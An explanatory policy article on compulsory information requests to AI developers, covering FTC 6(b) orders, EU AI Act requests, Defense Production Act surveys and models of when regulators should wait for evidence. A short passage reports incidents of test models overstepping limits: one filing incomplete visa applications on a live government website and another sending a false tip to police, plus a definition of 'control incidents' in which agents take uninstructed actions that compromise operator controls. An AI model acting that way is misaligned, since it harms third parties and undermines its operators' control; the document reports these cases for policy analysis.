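# Compulsory information requests to AI developers before binding safety rules

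## What a compulsory information request is and what it comes before

A compulsory information request is a legal demand that named firms provide data or documents by a set date, with a penalty for refusal or false answers. Regulators of chemicals, finance and other industries have used such requests for decades, often to learn how a business works before deciding whether to impose binding rules on it. AI developers (firms that train AI models) began receiving them more recently. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent orders to AI and cloud companies in January 2024 and to chatbot companies in September 2025. The European Commission sent its first requests under the EU's AI Act in August 2026.

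A compulsory information request requires a firm to provide information but does not tell it how to behave. In the United States, binding rules on its conduct usually come later, if they are adopted at all.

### What developers know and regulators lack

To write a workable rule, a regulator has to know how large a problem is, what causes it, which remedies exist and what each would cost. Firms hold most of that knowledge. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law review article on how regulators get information from industry, explains why. A firm runs its own tests, receives the complaints and owns the production process, and it can judge better than any outsider how long it would take to meet a new requirement. Government can try to reproduce this knowledge, but usually at great expense. When David Kessler, who headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)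 in the 1990s, wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine, agency chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. He learned far more from the companies' own patent applications and from industry informants.

For AI, the missing facts are test results, incident logs and details of training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists data acquisition, security practices, testing before release and effects after release as areas where outsiders know too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, similarly says that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for risks and how well their safeguards work.

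The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally and never sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a product on the market produces user complaints, press coverage and outside research, while an internal system produces none of these. The paper describes a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A legal power to request information solves only part of this problem. Under one federal bill that the paper examines, officials could demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

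Two incidents from 2026 show how this works in practice. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model under test at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October.

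In the case of the police tip, nobody, including the firm, knew of the problem for about two months. A request for incident logs yields only what the firm has noticed and written down. Coglianese and colleagues observe that firms have some reason not to look for problems, since knowing about one can bring pressure to fix it.

### Why firms keep quiet

An industry usually benefits when its firms stay silent, because whatever one firm tells the regulator can support stricter rules for all of them. But an individual firm can sometimes do better by revealing what it knows. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms, each of which either stays silent or reveals its information. The payoffs are illustrative, and firm A's are listed first.

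| | Both firms have the same interests | Firm B gains from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A silent, B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| A reveals, B silent | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have the same interests, each does best by staying silent as long as the other does, so both stay silent. But a firm that expects its rival to reveal information would rather reveal too, since it then gets 6 instead of 0. When firm B stands to gain, it reveals whatever A does, because it gets 11 instead of 10 if A stays silent and 6 instead of 0 if A reveals. Firm A can foresee this, so it also reveals and gets 4 instead of 0.

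In the 1970s, S.C. Johnson was a firm like B. Most aerosol makers opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, which damage the ozone layer, but S.C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small part of its range. It announced that it would stop using them altogether, and officials could see that a ban was feasible. A regulator can look for such a firm, or it can use rewards or threats to get firms to disclose what they know.

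A compulsory request changes the payoffs if the regulator fines firms that stay silent. In the left-hand game, a firm whose rival stays silent earns 10 by staying silent too and 8 by talking, so a fine of more than 2 makes talking the better choice. That assumes the regulator always notices silence. If it notices only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 20.

Regulators can easily spot an empty reply, but it is very difficult for them to notice and prove that a reply is incomplete. Coglianese and colleagues cite an amnesty at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which for five years waived penalties for chemical companies that submitted toxicity studies they should already have handed over. Companies submitted 11,000 of these studies, though some said that the rules had been unclear. Companies can also be selective about what they include in the information they do provide. The drug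 maker Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the medicine Oraflex, which reportedly killed about fifty people in the United States before the company withdrew it.

Another weakness of compulsion is that the regulator must already know enough to ask the right question, because a firm under orders rarely volunteers more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of facts for developers to disclose, but acknowledges that developers could treat any such list as the most they need to disclose. Agreed terms help somewhat. US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as, roughly, an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An official can therefore ask five developers about control incidents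 and get answers about the same kind of event.

For these reasons the 2004 article advises regulators to look for willing sources and talk to them informally before issuing orders, unless the matter is urgent or cooperation looks unlikely. The article bases this advice on a theory, some interviews and a set of cases, prominently Kessler's tobacco inquiry, and does not compare outcomes across agencies. The informal route also works best where the same officials and firms deal with each other for years, so that a firm caught lying faces consequences in later dealings. Most AI regulators are too new to have that leverage. Private contact also risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The article acknowledges this risk and considers it worth accepting in moderation.

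### Five instruments

Regulators can obtain information in several ways, which differ in who must answer, for how long, and whether anyone suspects a breach of the law.

1. A voluntary call for comment invites answers and obliges nobody. The FDA gathered information through public outreach before it proposed manufacturing rules for dietary supplements in 2003. Larger manufacturers contributed because they hoped that a rule would restrain less careful competitors.
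2. A single compulsory request puts a set of questions to named firms once. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to send such orders to seven chatbot companies, asking among other things how they limit harm to children and how they use personal information from conversations. These are "6(b) orders", after the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency study an industry without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.
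3. A standing reporting duty continues indefinitely and applies whenever a certain kind of event occurs. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident.
4. An investigative subpoena seeks evidence of a possible breach of existing law. The FTC sent subpoenas of this type, which it calls civil investigative demands, to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
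5. On-site inspection or testing lets officials look for themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

Inspection is the only one of these that gives the regulator facts the firm has not first selected. A single request is limited in another way because its answer covers only one moment. Kwon and Casper note that developers can retrain and reconnect their internal models continuously, without the fixed versions that customers would demand, so an accurate answer in March may describe a system that no longer exists by June. A standing duty keeps the regulator better informed as systems change, but it covers only the events its drafters thought to list.

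The line between voluntary and compulsory is less clear than the list suggests. The FDA had no authority to inspect cigarette plants, yet the head of Philip Morris agreed to show FDA staff around one, most likely because he hoped to soften the rule he expected.

In the United States, a "request for information" is usually a voluntary call for comment, open to anyone, while in the EU the term means an investigative instrument. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the European Commission can send such requests to providers of general-purpose AI models under Article 91 of the AI Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. American readers may mistake these requests for an open consultation.

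### Where a request falls in the making of a rule

Rulemaking is the procedure by which an agency turns a concern into a binding requirement. The main US law on rulemaking is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Transparency in Federal Agencies' Use and Dissemination of Science* says the Act requires public notice and opportunities for the public to take part. The agency gathers evidence, proposes a rule, takes comments and issues a final rule, which courts often review.

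An example from car safety shows the order. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration needed to know how far heat, underinflation, tyre design and vehicle design each contributed. In this evidence stage, the agency published an engineering analysis in October 2001. It proposed a new tyre standard in March 2002 and invited written comments from manufacturers and everyone else. It issued the final rule in June 2003. A company that objects to such a rule can then challenge it in court, where judges will ask whether the agency gave reasons and supported them with the evidence it had assembled.

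A compulsory request belongs mainly at the start of this sequence, before the proposal. Public comments seem to add few of the missing facts later, even though industry files most of them and some run to hundreds of pages. In a 2004 study cited by Coglianese and colleagues, the political scientist William West examined sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before issuing them. Only one changed substantially because of new empirical information in public comments, while fourteen changed because of informal political processes. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect, because an agency has largely made up its mind by the time it publishes a proposal, and firms choose what to tell it in their comments.

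Requests have a second use later in the rulemaking process. Officials cannot base a rule on something they learned in a private conversation, because the public justification has to include the evidence the rule depends on. A compulsory request can give them the same fact from a source they can cite. In 2003, tips from insiders about improper trading in mutual funds helped the Securities and Exchange Commission decide what to order the funds to disclose.

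Good evidence does not guarantee a rule. Kessler's team at the FDA assembled a detailed case that cigarettes were devices for delivering nicotine, and the agency issued a rule based on it. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had no authority to regulate tobacco, a problem that more data would not have solved.

In the EU, by contrast, binding rules came before the requests. The Commission sent its August 2026 requests under Article 91 to check whether providers comply with obligations already in force, though what it learns may also influence later rules.

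### Why a duty to report is not a safety standard

A reporting duty is legally binding, so a developer that misses the 15-day deadline in SB 53 has broken the law. But a developer that reports on time has met the duty in full, however serious the incident was. An enforceable standard, by contrast, sets out how a firm must behave or what its product must achieve, with penalties for violations.

In the earlier example of the visa applications, a developer under a reporting duty does wrong only if it tells the government late or not at all. If the law instead prohibited developers from running test agents with access to live government websites, the developer would have been in breach before the model filed the first form, and prompt reporting would not have cured the breach.

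The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places California's SB 53 among laws with transparency requirements, and considers it too early to assess how such laws affect actual risk. Kwon and Casper find that SB 53 requires summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, with no independent check. Developers' own safety frameworks contain wording that looks more like a standard. One version of OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level of capability until safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI chose that threshold and can change it, which a firm cannot do with a limit set by a regulator.

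Reporting can still lead to a standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that reports of actual harm let officials see which problems existing authorities can already handle and where they need new powers. For that to happen, someone has to read the reports and decide what to do, and a duty to file them doesn't guarantee either.

For any request to AI developers, it is worth asking what decision the data will inform and by when. The stated aim of the FTC's January 2024 orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI was to build "a better internal understanding" of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies and their effect on competition. This aim describes a subject of study and isn't tied to a particular decision. Claims Journal (2025) noted of the chatbot orders that the agency generally publishes a report after analysing the answers, which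 can take years. In an order that answered both questions, the agency might state that it will decide by the following June whether to require outside testing before release, and that it needs the past two years of test results to do so.

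## Deciding whether to ask first or to regulate first

An agency that orders data for a decision next June has chosen to learn first and regulate later. It could instead write a rule from what it knows today and correct it as information comes in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this choice as an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI risks builds up slowly while the technology changes quickly, so a government may adopt a useless or harmful policy if it acts early, or leave people unprotected if it waits.

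### The case for asking first

A rule written before regulators have gathered information from developers can miss the hazard. Several AI laws decide which developers must comply by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶. Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds it a weak guide to danger, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and partly because developers now also get better results by using more computing power when the model runs. A rule based on training compute alone would leave out a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. The California report would use training compute only as a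 first filter.

A poor first rule can also block a better one. The first US tobacco regulation, in 1966, required only one line on cigarette packs, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning while holding internal research that confirmed the harm. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. If officials had obtained the research first, they would have had grounds to insist on a stronger warning.

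Some politicians, investors and academics want evidence of AI's risks before regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect examples of this view, which they dispute, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

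Asking about marginal risk is reasonable, and a compulsory request can help measure that risk. A developer that has compared what novices achieve with its model and with a search engine, for example, already has part of the evidence.

### The case against waiting

If the hazard is real, people suffer harm while the regulator is still learning, and action may become harder in the meantime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems interact with each other and with society in ways that can set off cascades, so decisive information may arrive only when intervention costs more or achieves less. The California report gives the internet as an example. Its designers built the early network for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, got into 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The authorities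 prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became locked in as the network grew into a commercial system. By the time there was plenty of evidence, it was too late to build in security cheaply.

A clean record is weak evidence that an unprecedented accident won't happen. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

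Opponents of regulation can also keep demanding more evidence indefinitely. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, each time insisting that the science was not yet settled. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the Lofgren letter of 2024. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) draws the same parallel with tobacco and blames corporate influence over AI research.

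The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because someone who had honestly looked for evidence and found none would use much the same words. A better test is whether the person asking for evidence will say what evidence would be enough. Someone who refuses is asking for delay, whatever the motive. A commentary in Transformer, an AI policy publication, proposes this test, asking those who want evidence-based regulation to offer concrete triggers for action, or "if-then commitments". For instance, a government could announce that outside testing will become compulsory before release if any developer's tests show a model breaking into a protected network unaided.

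A more practical problem is that the records may not exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in court. A regulator that sends a request to a firm following this advice will learn very little. To get useful answers, the regulator may first need a binding rule that requires developers to test and keep records.

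### What each side would collect, and when it would act

Casper and colleagues resolve part of the dilemma by distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to hurry process regulation, which costs less and produces the missing knowledge. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including model registration, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, and incident reports. As of February 2025, they credited the EU with nine and the United States with one, a national AI institute. California has since added incident reporting through SB 53.

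Rishi Bommasani and colleagues belong to the camp that Casper and colleagues criticised. In a 2024 article, they argued that if policymakers want to commit heavily, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues replied that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were so vague that existing work arguably met them already. They also complained that five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. In July 2025, an expanded group published a fuller version in the journal *Science* that listed company ties and made more specific proposals. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary from the university institute where several of them work, stresses the need to combine scattered findings and build scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

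Bommasani was one of the lead writers of the California report of June 2025, and several other people worked on both, so the report is not an independent third opinion. It does take a broader view of evidence, arguing that simulations and historical comparisons should count alongside observed harm. Its example is that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

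| | What government would collect now | When it would restrict conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Registrations, risk assessments, incident reports and other records, all as legal duties | Later, if the evidence persuades lawmakers |
| Bommasani and colleagues in *Science* | Safety practices and test results, by law; reports of harm after release | Under if-then rules, which they leave to future work |
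| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Reports of harmful events, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users; disclosures on data, safety, security and testing | While the opportunity is still open, on predictions as well as observed harm |

All three documents recommend that government collect more information immediately, much of it by compulsion. The two camps disagree mainly about the burden of proof for any further step, and none of the documents specifies which finding, by which date, should lead to a binding limit on what developers do. The California report comes closest to acknowledging this gap. It warns of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure without any real change, and recommends a concrete plan for basing decisions on the data.

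Replies from 2026 have not filled this gap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, and revise controls as they learn, but avoid broad restrictions based only on speculation. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a regulator with an even chance of being right whether to act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at who supplies the evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy. It separates "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the choice to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens it. Developers answering a compulsory request have an interest in the result, so an agency that questions only developers may hear little about remedies they dislike.

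### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose a practice common among developers may be dangerous. If it is, it will do harm worth 20 a year for the next five years. A rule would stop the harm and cost 8 a year. The regulator can also send a request for information, which costs nothing and brings a conclusive answer after *d* years.

Suppose the probability of danger is 0.5. The expected harm is then 10 a year, so a rule adopted now gains an average of 2 a year, or 10 over the five years. A regulator that waits will adopt the rule only if the practice proves dangerous, in which case the rule gains 12 a year for the remaining years. Since the chance of that is 0.5, waiting gains an average of 6 × (5 − *d*). This exceeds the 10 gained by adopting the rule now only if *d* is under about 3.3 years.

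Waiting saves the cost of a useless rule but gives up the benefit of a useful one for as long as the delay lasts. With *p* as the probability of danger, waiting pays when

$$p \times 12 \times d \;<\; (1-p) \times 8 \times 5$$

The limit falls to about 1.4 years at a probability of 0.7, and to a little over four months at 0.9. Below 0.4, a rule adopted now would cost more than it is expected to save, so the regulator loses nothing by asking first. An FTC study can take years to produce a published report, so a regulator that is already fairly sure of the danger will seldom benefit from waiting for one.

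In practice, the answers are not conclusive, because firms hand over only what they have noticed and recorded. Suppose a request detects a real danger 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the probability that the danger is real is 0.5, the request has a 30% chance of finding something. Waiting is then worth 3.6 × (5 − *d*), and the limit drops from 3.3 years to about 2.2.

If the probability of danger is 0.7, waiting for answers to this weaker request makes no sense. A clean answer would lower the probability only to about 0.48, still above the 0.4 threshold, so the regulator would adopt the rule whatever the firms replied. Before deciding to wait, an agency should therefore ask whether any likely answer would change its decision.

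### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that harm stops when the rule begins. Some harm continues, as when stolen model weights have spread too widely to be recovered. If each year of a dangerous practice also caused another 20 in lasting damage, the limit at even odds would fall from 3.3 years to 1.25. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simple climate model. When delay does no permanent damage, waiting is better, and its advantage grows with how much uncertainty the new evidence removes. Once the penalty for delay is large enough, acting now is better. The studies it cites find that this is typically the case for realistic climate figures, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

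Economists have also asked whether expecting to learn more later should make people more careful today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich showed that the answer depends on how the decision-maker values later outcomes, whether or not the first decision can be undone. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) builds on their work.

The technology may also change before the answer arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the related question of when during AI development to pause and learn about safety. Knowledge about one generation of systems may carry over only partly to the next. If half of it still applies after each step up in capability, a quarter applies after two steps. Learning early protects more of the development that follows, but the knowledge has more time to become outdated. In the paper's basic scenario, where knowledge carries over fully and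 research is equally productive throughout, learning first is best.

Out-of-date information mostly weakens a regulator's case for waiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, by the time firms reply, they have replaced the practice with a new one that is just as likely to be dangerous and that the same rule would cover. Half the time, the regulator will have waited for nothing, and the limit at even odds falls from 3.3 years to 2.5.

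A request also costs money. The California report cites an estimate that a compulsory reporting scheme for cyber incidents would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. Somebody still has to read the answers to a single set of questions sent to seven firms, but that costs far less.

But the difficulty of repealing a rule is a reason to ask first, and it is the most important consideration. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a government that must spend money it can't recover on a regulation, without knowing the future costs of pollution. This gives the government a reason to wait for information, which it must weigh against the damage done in the meantime. In the invented example, "regulate now" meant a permanent rule that stayed in force even if the practice turned out to be safe. The comparison would be very different if the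 regulator could withdraw the rule.

### Interim rules and requests sent with a draft

An interim rule takes effect at once and ends on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. The agency sends its information request the day the rule takes effect and uses the answers to decide whether to renew it. If the answers are conclusive and the chance of danger is 50%, the three policies compare as follows.

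| Years until the answer | Permanent rule now | Wait for the answer | Interim rule, dropped if the practice is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The interim rule beats waiting in every row, because it gains an average of 2 for each year that would otherwise pass without protection. So in this example the case for waiting depends entirely on how hard it is to undo a rule. If the answer takes a year, waiting is better if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that a useless rule will stay in force. One-off costs also favour waiting. If firms must spend 5 at the start to comply, waiting is better if the answer arrives within fifteen months. Below a probability of 0.4, waiting beats the interim rule anyway.

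A useless rule is more likely to lapse if it has an expiry date, because it then ends unless someone acts to keep it. Calling a rule temporary doesn't ensure that it ends. China called its 2023 rules on generative AI "Interim Measures", and Casper and colleagues still listed them as in force in February 2025.

The expiry date also gives firms a reason to stall. A company that expects a costly rule to lapse in two years gains nothing by sending evidence that would justify renewing it. The agency can address this by letting the rule lapse only for firms that have answered in full, which gives a company with reassuring data a reason to send it promptly. US pesticide law has a rough counterpart in conditional registration, which lets a manufacturer sell a product while it completes outstanding studies. The California report cites conditional registrations as an example of flexibility that avoids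 disrupting crop production. Unlike the pesticide maker, the AI developer would start under a restriction rather than with permission, but in both cases the provisional decision is tied to a duty to produce data.

A poorly informed agency should also be able to write the interim rule. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) might offer a candidate, an adaptive cap on how fast a firm may scale up a technology. The paper distinguishes learning by doing, where scaling up reveals the technology's effects, from learning by waiting, where knowledge improves with time. Scaling up risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that an adaptive cap gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways firms might learn, so the regulator need not know what the firm knows. The regulator does need some measure of scale, which for AI again raises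 the problem of counting compute.

The other middle course is to publish a proposed rule and send the request with it. The example assumed that a rule takes effect as soon as the agency wants one, but the tyre standard that followed the Firestone blowouts took fifteen months from proposal to final rule. Suppose the example's rule takes as long, and the request takes a year. If the agency asks first and drafts afterwards, the rule is in place after two years and three months, and the value at even odds is 16.5. If it does both at once, the answers still arrive before the final decision, the rule is in place a year sooner, and the value rises to 22.5.

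Publishing a draft rule also gives firms less reason to stay silent. Before there is a proposal, silence may mean that no rule ever comes. Afterward, silence leaves the draft as it stands, so a firm that thinks the draft is mistaken has to show why. But officials may have made up their minds by then, as West's study of public comments suggests they often have, and look in the answers only for support for their draft. An agency can guard against this by stating in the proposal which findings would lead it to change or drop the rule.

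## Finding a legal power in the United States

An agency needs a statute that lets it demand answers from developers, whether or not it has drafted a rule. After the Firestone blowouts, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could order manufacturers to hand over data and could also set the standard their tyres had to meet. Congress has not given any agency both powers over AI models. Officials have instead relied on the FTC Act of 1914, which deals with unfair business practices, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president secure supplies for national defence.

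| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What refusal costs | Where the answers can lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(b) order | The FTC | A wish to study an industry | A daily fine, or a court order | A published study, or evidence for a rule against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC | A possible breach of consumer or competition law | A court order, then penalties for contempt | A lawsuit or settlement, and only indirectly a rule |
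| Survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The president, acting through the Commerce Department | A need for information to administer the Act, including studies of industries that matter for defence | For wilful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | A report to the government |

### What the FTC can demand

Under section 6(b), the FTC can order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and management. The January 2024 orders on AI partnerships gave the companies 45 days to answer. According to the FTC, the questions covered the companies' agreements, the strategic reasons for them and how they affected decisions about new products. The agency also asked what the companies had told other governments on the same subjects, which let it compare the answers.

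The FTC's most recent 6(b) study concerns pricing, but a study of AI safety would work in much the same way. On 28 October 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to send orders to nine airlines, ride-share firms, food-delivery firms and retailers about their use of personal data to set prices and pay. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, each company's lawyers must discuss the order with FTC staff within 14 days, and the full answer is due within 45. Most questions cover the period since January 2023. The requested documents include employees' chat messages and their conversations with AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT. A company that objects can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order.

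The agency also criticised its own 2024 pricing study for questioning consultancies instead of the businesses that set the prices, and said it had learned nothing about actual pricing decisions. A study of AI safety could fail in the same way if it questioned auditors and cloud providers but not developers.

Section 6(b) allows annual reports as well as special ones, so the FTC could require AI developers to report every year instead of once. It used this power in the 1970s to make several hundred large manufacturers file yearly figures for each line of business. The companies sued, and in 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the programme.

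The fine for ignoring a 6(b) order is small. Congress set it at $100 a day, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies the company of its default, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. Even at $1,000 a day, a year of fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Companies comply mainly because a court can order them to, and defying a court order can cost far more. Lying is riskier than not responding, because wilfully making a false statement in a required report is a crime that carries up to three years in prison.

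Before the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, the commissioners must pass a resolution that defines the subject of the investigation. A single commissioner can then sign each demand under it. In November 2023 the FTC passed such a resolution for AI products and services, lasting ten years. Each demand must describe the suspected conduct and name the law it may breach. A demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may hold relevant information, including organisations the FTC could not sue. If the recipient refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and penalties begin only if the recipient then disobeys the court.

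A 6(b) order is better than a civil investigative demand for learning about an industry. The FTC can use it to ask several companies the same questions and can publish the findings, as long as it leaves out trade secrets and confidential business information. Material from a civil investigative demand generally stays confidential unless it comes out in litigation, so the agency can't easily cite it in public as the reason for a rule.

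### What kind of rule the FTC could write

The FTC can issue binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices under section 18 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Offering a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm could fit this definition. Offering an agent that files forms on a State Department website fits it less easily, because the injured party is the government. A general safety rule for developers would therefore go beyond the FTC's clear authority, but a narrower rule on products sold to the public might not.

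Section 18 rulemaking also has more requirements than ordinary rulemaking. The FTC must publish an advance notice before the proposal itself, hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and show that the practice is widespread. A 6(b) study can help show how common a practice is, since answers from seven companies may reveal that five of them do the same thing. The FTC can also point to orders it has already issued against individual firms. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's rule on cancelling subscriptions because the agency had skipped another required step, an economic analysis.

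The FTC can sue to change a company's conduct without first making a rule. Its settlements typically last twenty years and can require specific safeguards and outside audits, but they bind only the company that signs. If the FTC wins a contested case before its own commissioners, it can also seek penalties from other companies that do the same thing and know that the FTC has declared it unlawful. This is about as close to a general standard as the FTC can get through individual cases, and it comes after the harm has occurred.

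### A survey power written for defence

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is broader than either FTC power. It lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect premises, as far as necessary to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out these studies. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America listed a survey under the Act that asked about 500 manufacturers what holds back 3D printing in defence production.

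President Joe Biden applied this power to AI in an executive order of 30 October 2023. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are highly capable general models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from interference;
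- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The two main thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at full theoretical speed, would need

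$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about twelve days, to train a model that reached the training threshold. Real training runs use only part of that speed and would take longer.

The administration began to put the duty into effect in late January 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey of developers. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar". But the order did not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad test result. The companies also didn't yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, as Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, so officials would have struggled to compare one developer's results with another's.

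In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same would apply to clusters, for which the proposal raised the connection speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so officials would know it had not stopped replying. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. It took comments until 11 October.

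Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his own AI policy. The Commerce Department never issued the final rule.

The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. It depended on one president's instruction to the Commerce Department, so Trump could withdraw that instruction without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or reasons that would satisfy a court. A final rule would have been a little harder to remove, because the Defense Production Act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on regulations, including those that repeal other regulations. A statute would have protected the duty much better, because the president would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it.

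A final rule would still have required only reports. Section 705 gives the Commerce Department no authority to decide how safe a model must be or to stop a developer from training one. Other parts of the Act give the president considerable power over companies, mainly to get them to produce things. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Department of War had threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to remove safeguards from Claude. An administration can thus press for fewer safety measures using the same law that once required developers to report safety tests.

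Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but the administration was still using the Act in October 2026, when it invoked it to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production*. If section 705 remains in force, a president could order new surveys of AI developers, and a successor could cancel them, without asking Congress.

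### The FTC inquiry of 2026

The FTC's inquiry into AI agents began in the summer of 2026 and became public on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it covered the two developers and METR, a nonprofit research group that both had used to analyse safety incidents. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry.

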